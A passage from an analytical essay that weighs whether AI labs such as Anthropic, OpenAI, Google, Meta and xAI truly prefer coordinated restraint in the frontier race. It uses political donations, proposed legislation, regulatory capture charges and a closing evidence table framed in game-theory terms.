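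Altman and Brockman also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This statement compares a world without superintelligence to one in which people have lost control. Someone who expects people to keep control can agree with it and still prefer the race to a halt.

Political spending is harder to dismiss than public statements because it costs money. Brockman is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against supporters of state AI laws and favours a single national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both were paying to influence rules that would bind all the large companies. However, Brockman's donations were personal, and a donor who dislikes fifty sets of state rules may still want one strict federal law.

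The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, may provide a better test. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, it would make safety reports a federal requirement and create an emergency shutdown power, but would also permanently override state laws. A company might support the bill only to escape those laws. Its response to an amendment that kept the shutdown power but dropped the override would show which part it wanted.

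### Charges of capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025) reported the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judged, from long experience of corporate claims, that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar charge after the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow let incumbents keep out new competitors.

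Amodei answers that Anthropic has tried to spare smaller companies. Lawfare reports that he points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, some of whose requirements apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups reply that the exemptions don't remove all of the burden. The exemptions are still evidence against the simplest charge, that Anthropic wants to keep small firms out, since a company with that aim would want the rules to cover them. But Anthropic could still want to slow its large rivals or stay ahead of them.

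Other critics point to the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's call in June came only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. A wish to impress investors might explain when Anthropic spoke, but it doesn't explain Amodei's work on AI risks in 2016, before the company existed. A company can also have a commercial motive and a real preference for restraint at the same time, as in the Chicago model, where it wants common rules because they are good for its business.

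### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's statements and releases seem to conflict. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September proposal. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. If Google expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep competing, these releases show only that it prefers mutual competition (P) to holding back alone (S). They would be evidence that it prefers competing while others hold back (T) to mutual restraint (R) if it believed that its rivals had actually slowed down. Anthropic had disclosed its training delay by late October but was still selling new models in November, so Google had little reason to believe this.

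The chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed the staff letter, but in August PYMNTS contrasted Meta with OpenAI, describing Meta as speeding up. That description could be accurate despite the signature, since a scientist who signs in a personal capacity does not set the company's pace. Meta's preference depends mostly on Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of its votes, so his answer on whether he would support an enforceable rule would be better evidence of what the company wants than another hundred staff signatures.

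Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause, and founded xAI the same year. Starting a company when nobody else has paused is consistent with wanting everyone to pause. His support for SB 1047 is better evidence of that, because the law would have covered xAI too. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time, and xAI was behind, so he had other reasons to favour a rule that might slow the leaders. His response to a binding limit would be more informative if xAI were ahead.

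| Evidence | Ranking it bears on | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep racing while their rivals race | P above S | Fits all three games |
| Hassabis favours a pause that everyone joins | R above P, for a full pause | The remark is free and nobody expects the condition to hold |
| Staff sign *Pacing the Frontier* | R above P, for the option of slowing down | Most signatories do not decide; they ask for tools, not a slower pace now |
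| Amodei calls for pacing but rejects a pause | R above P for a slower race; perhaps P above R for a halt | Publicity; a wish to preserve a lead |
| OpenAI's 2025 clause and Anthropic's 2026 policy change | P above S | Less confidence that rivals would follow |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and waits 14 days | R above P, if the cost was real | Protection against theft; a lead long enough to spare the time; publicity |
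| OpenAI pauses training | R above P, but only weakly | Repairs after an incident; fear of lawsuits |
| Anthropic backs binding laws | R above P, for the restraint in the law | Burdens on large rivals; reputation |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits without an enforcer | R above P, but only weakly | A company in Deadlock could sign and ignore them |
| Brockman funds opponents of state AI laws | P above R, but only weakly | A preference for one federal law; personal views |
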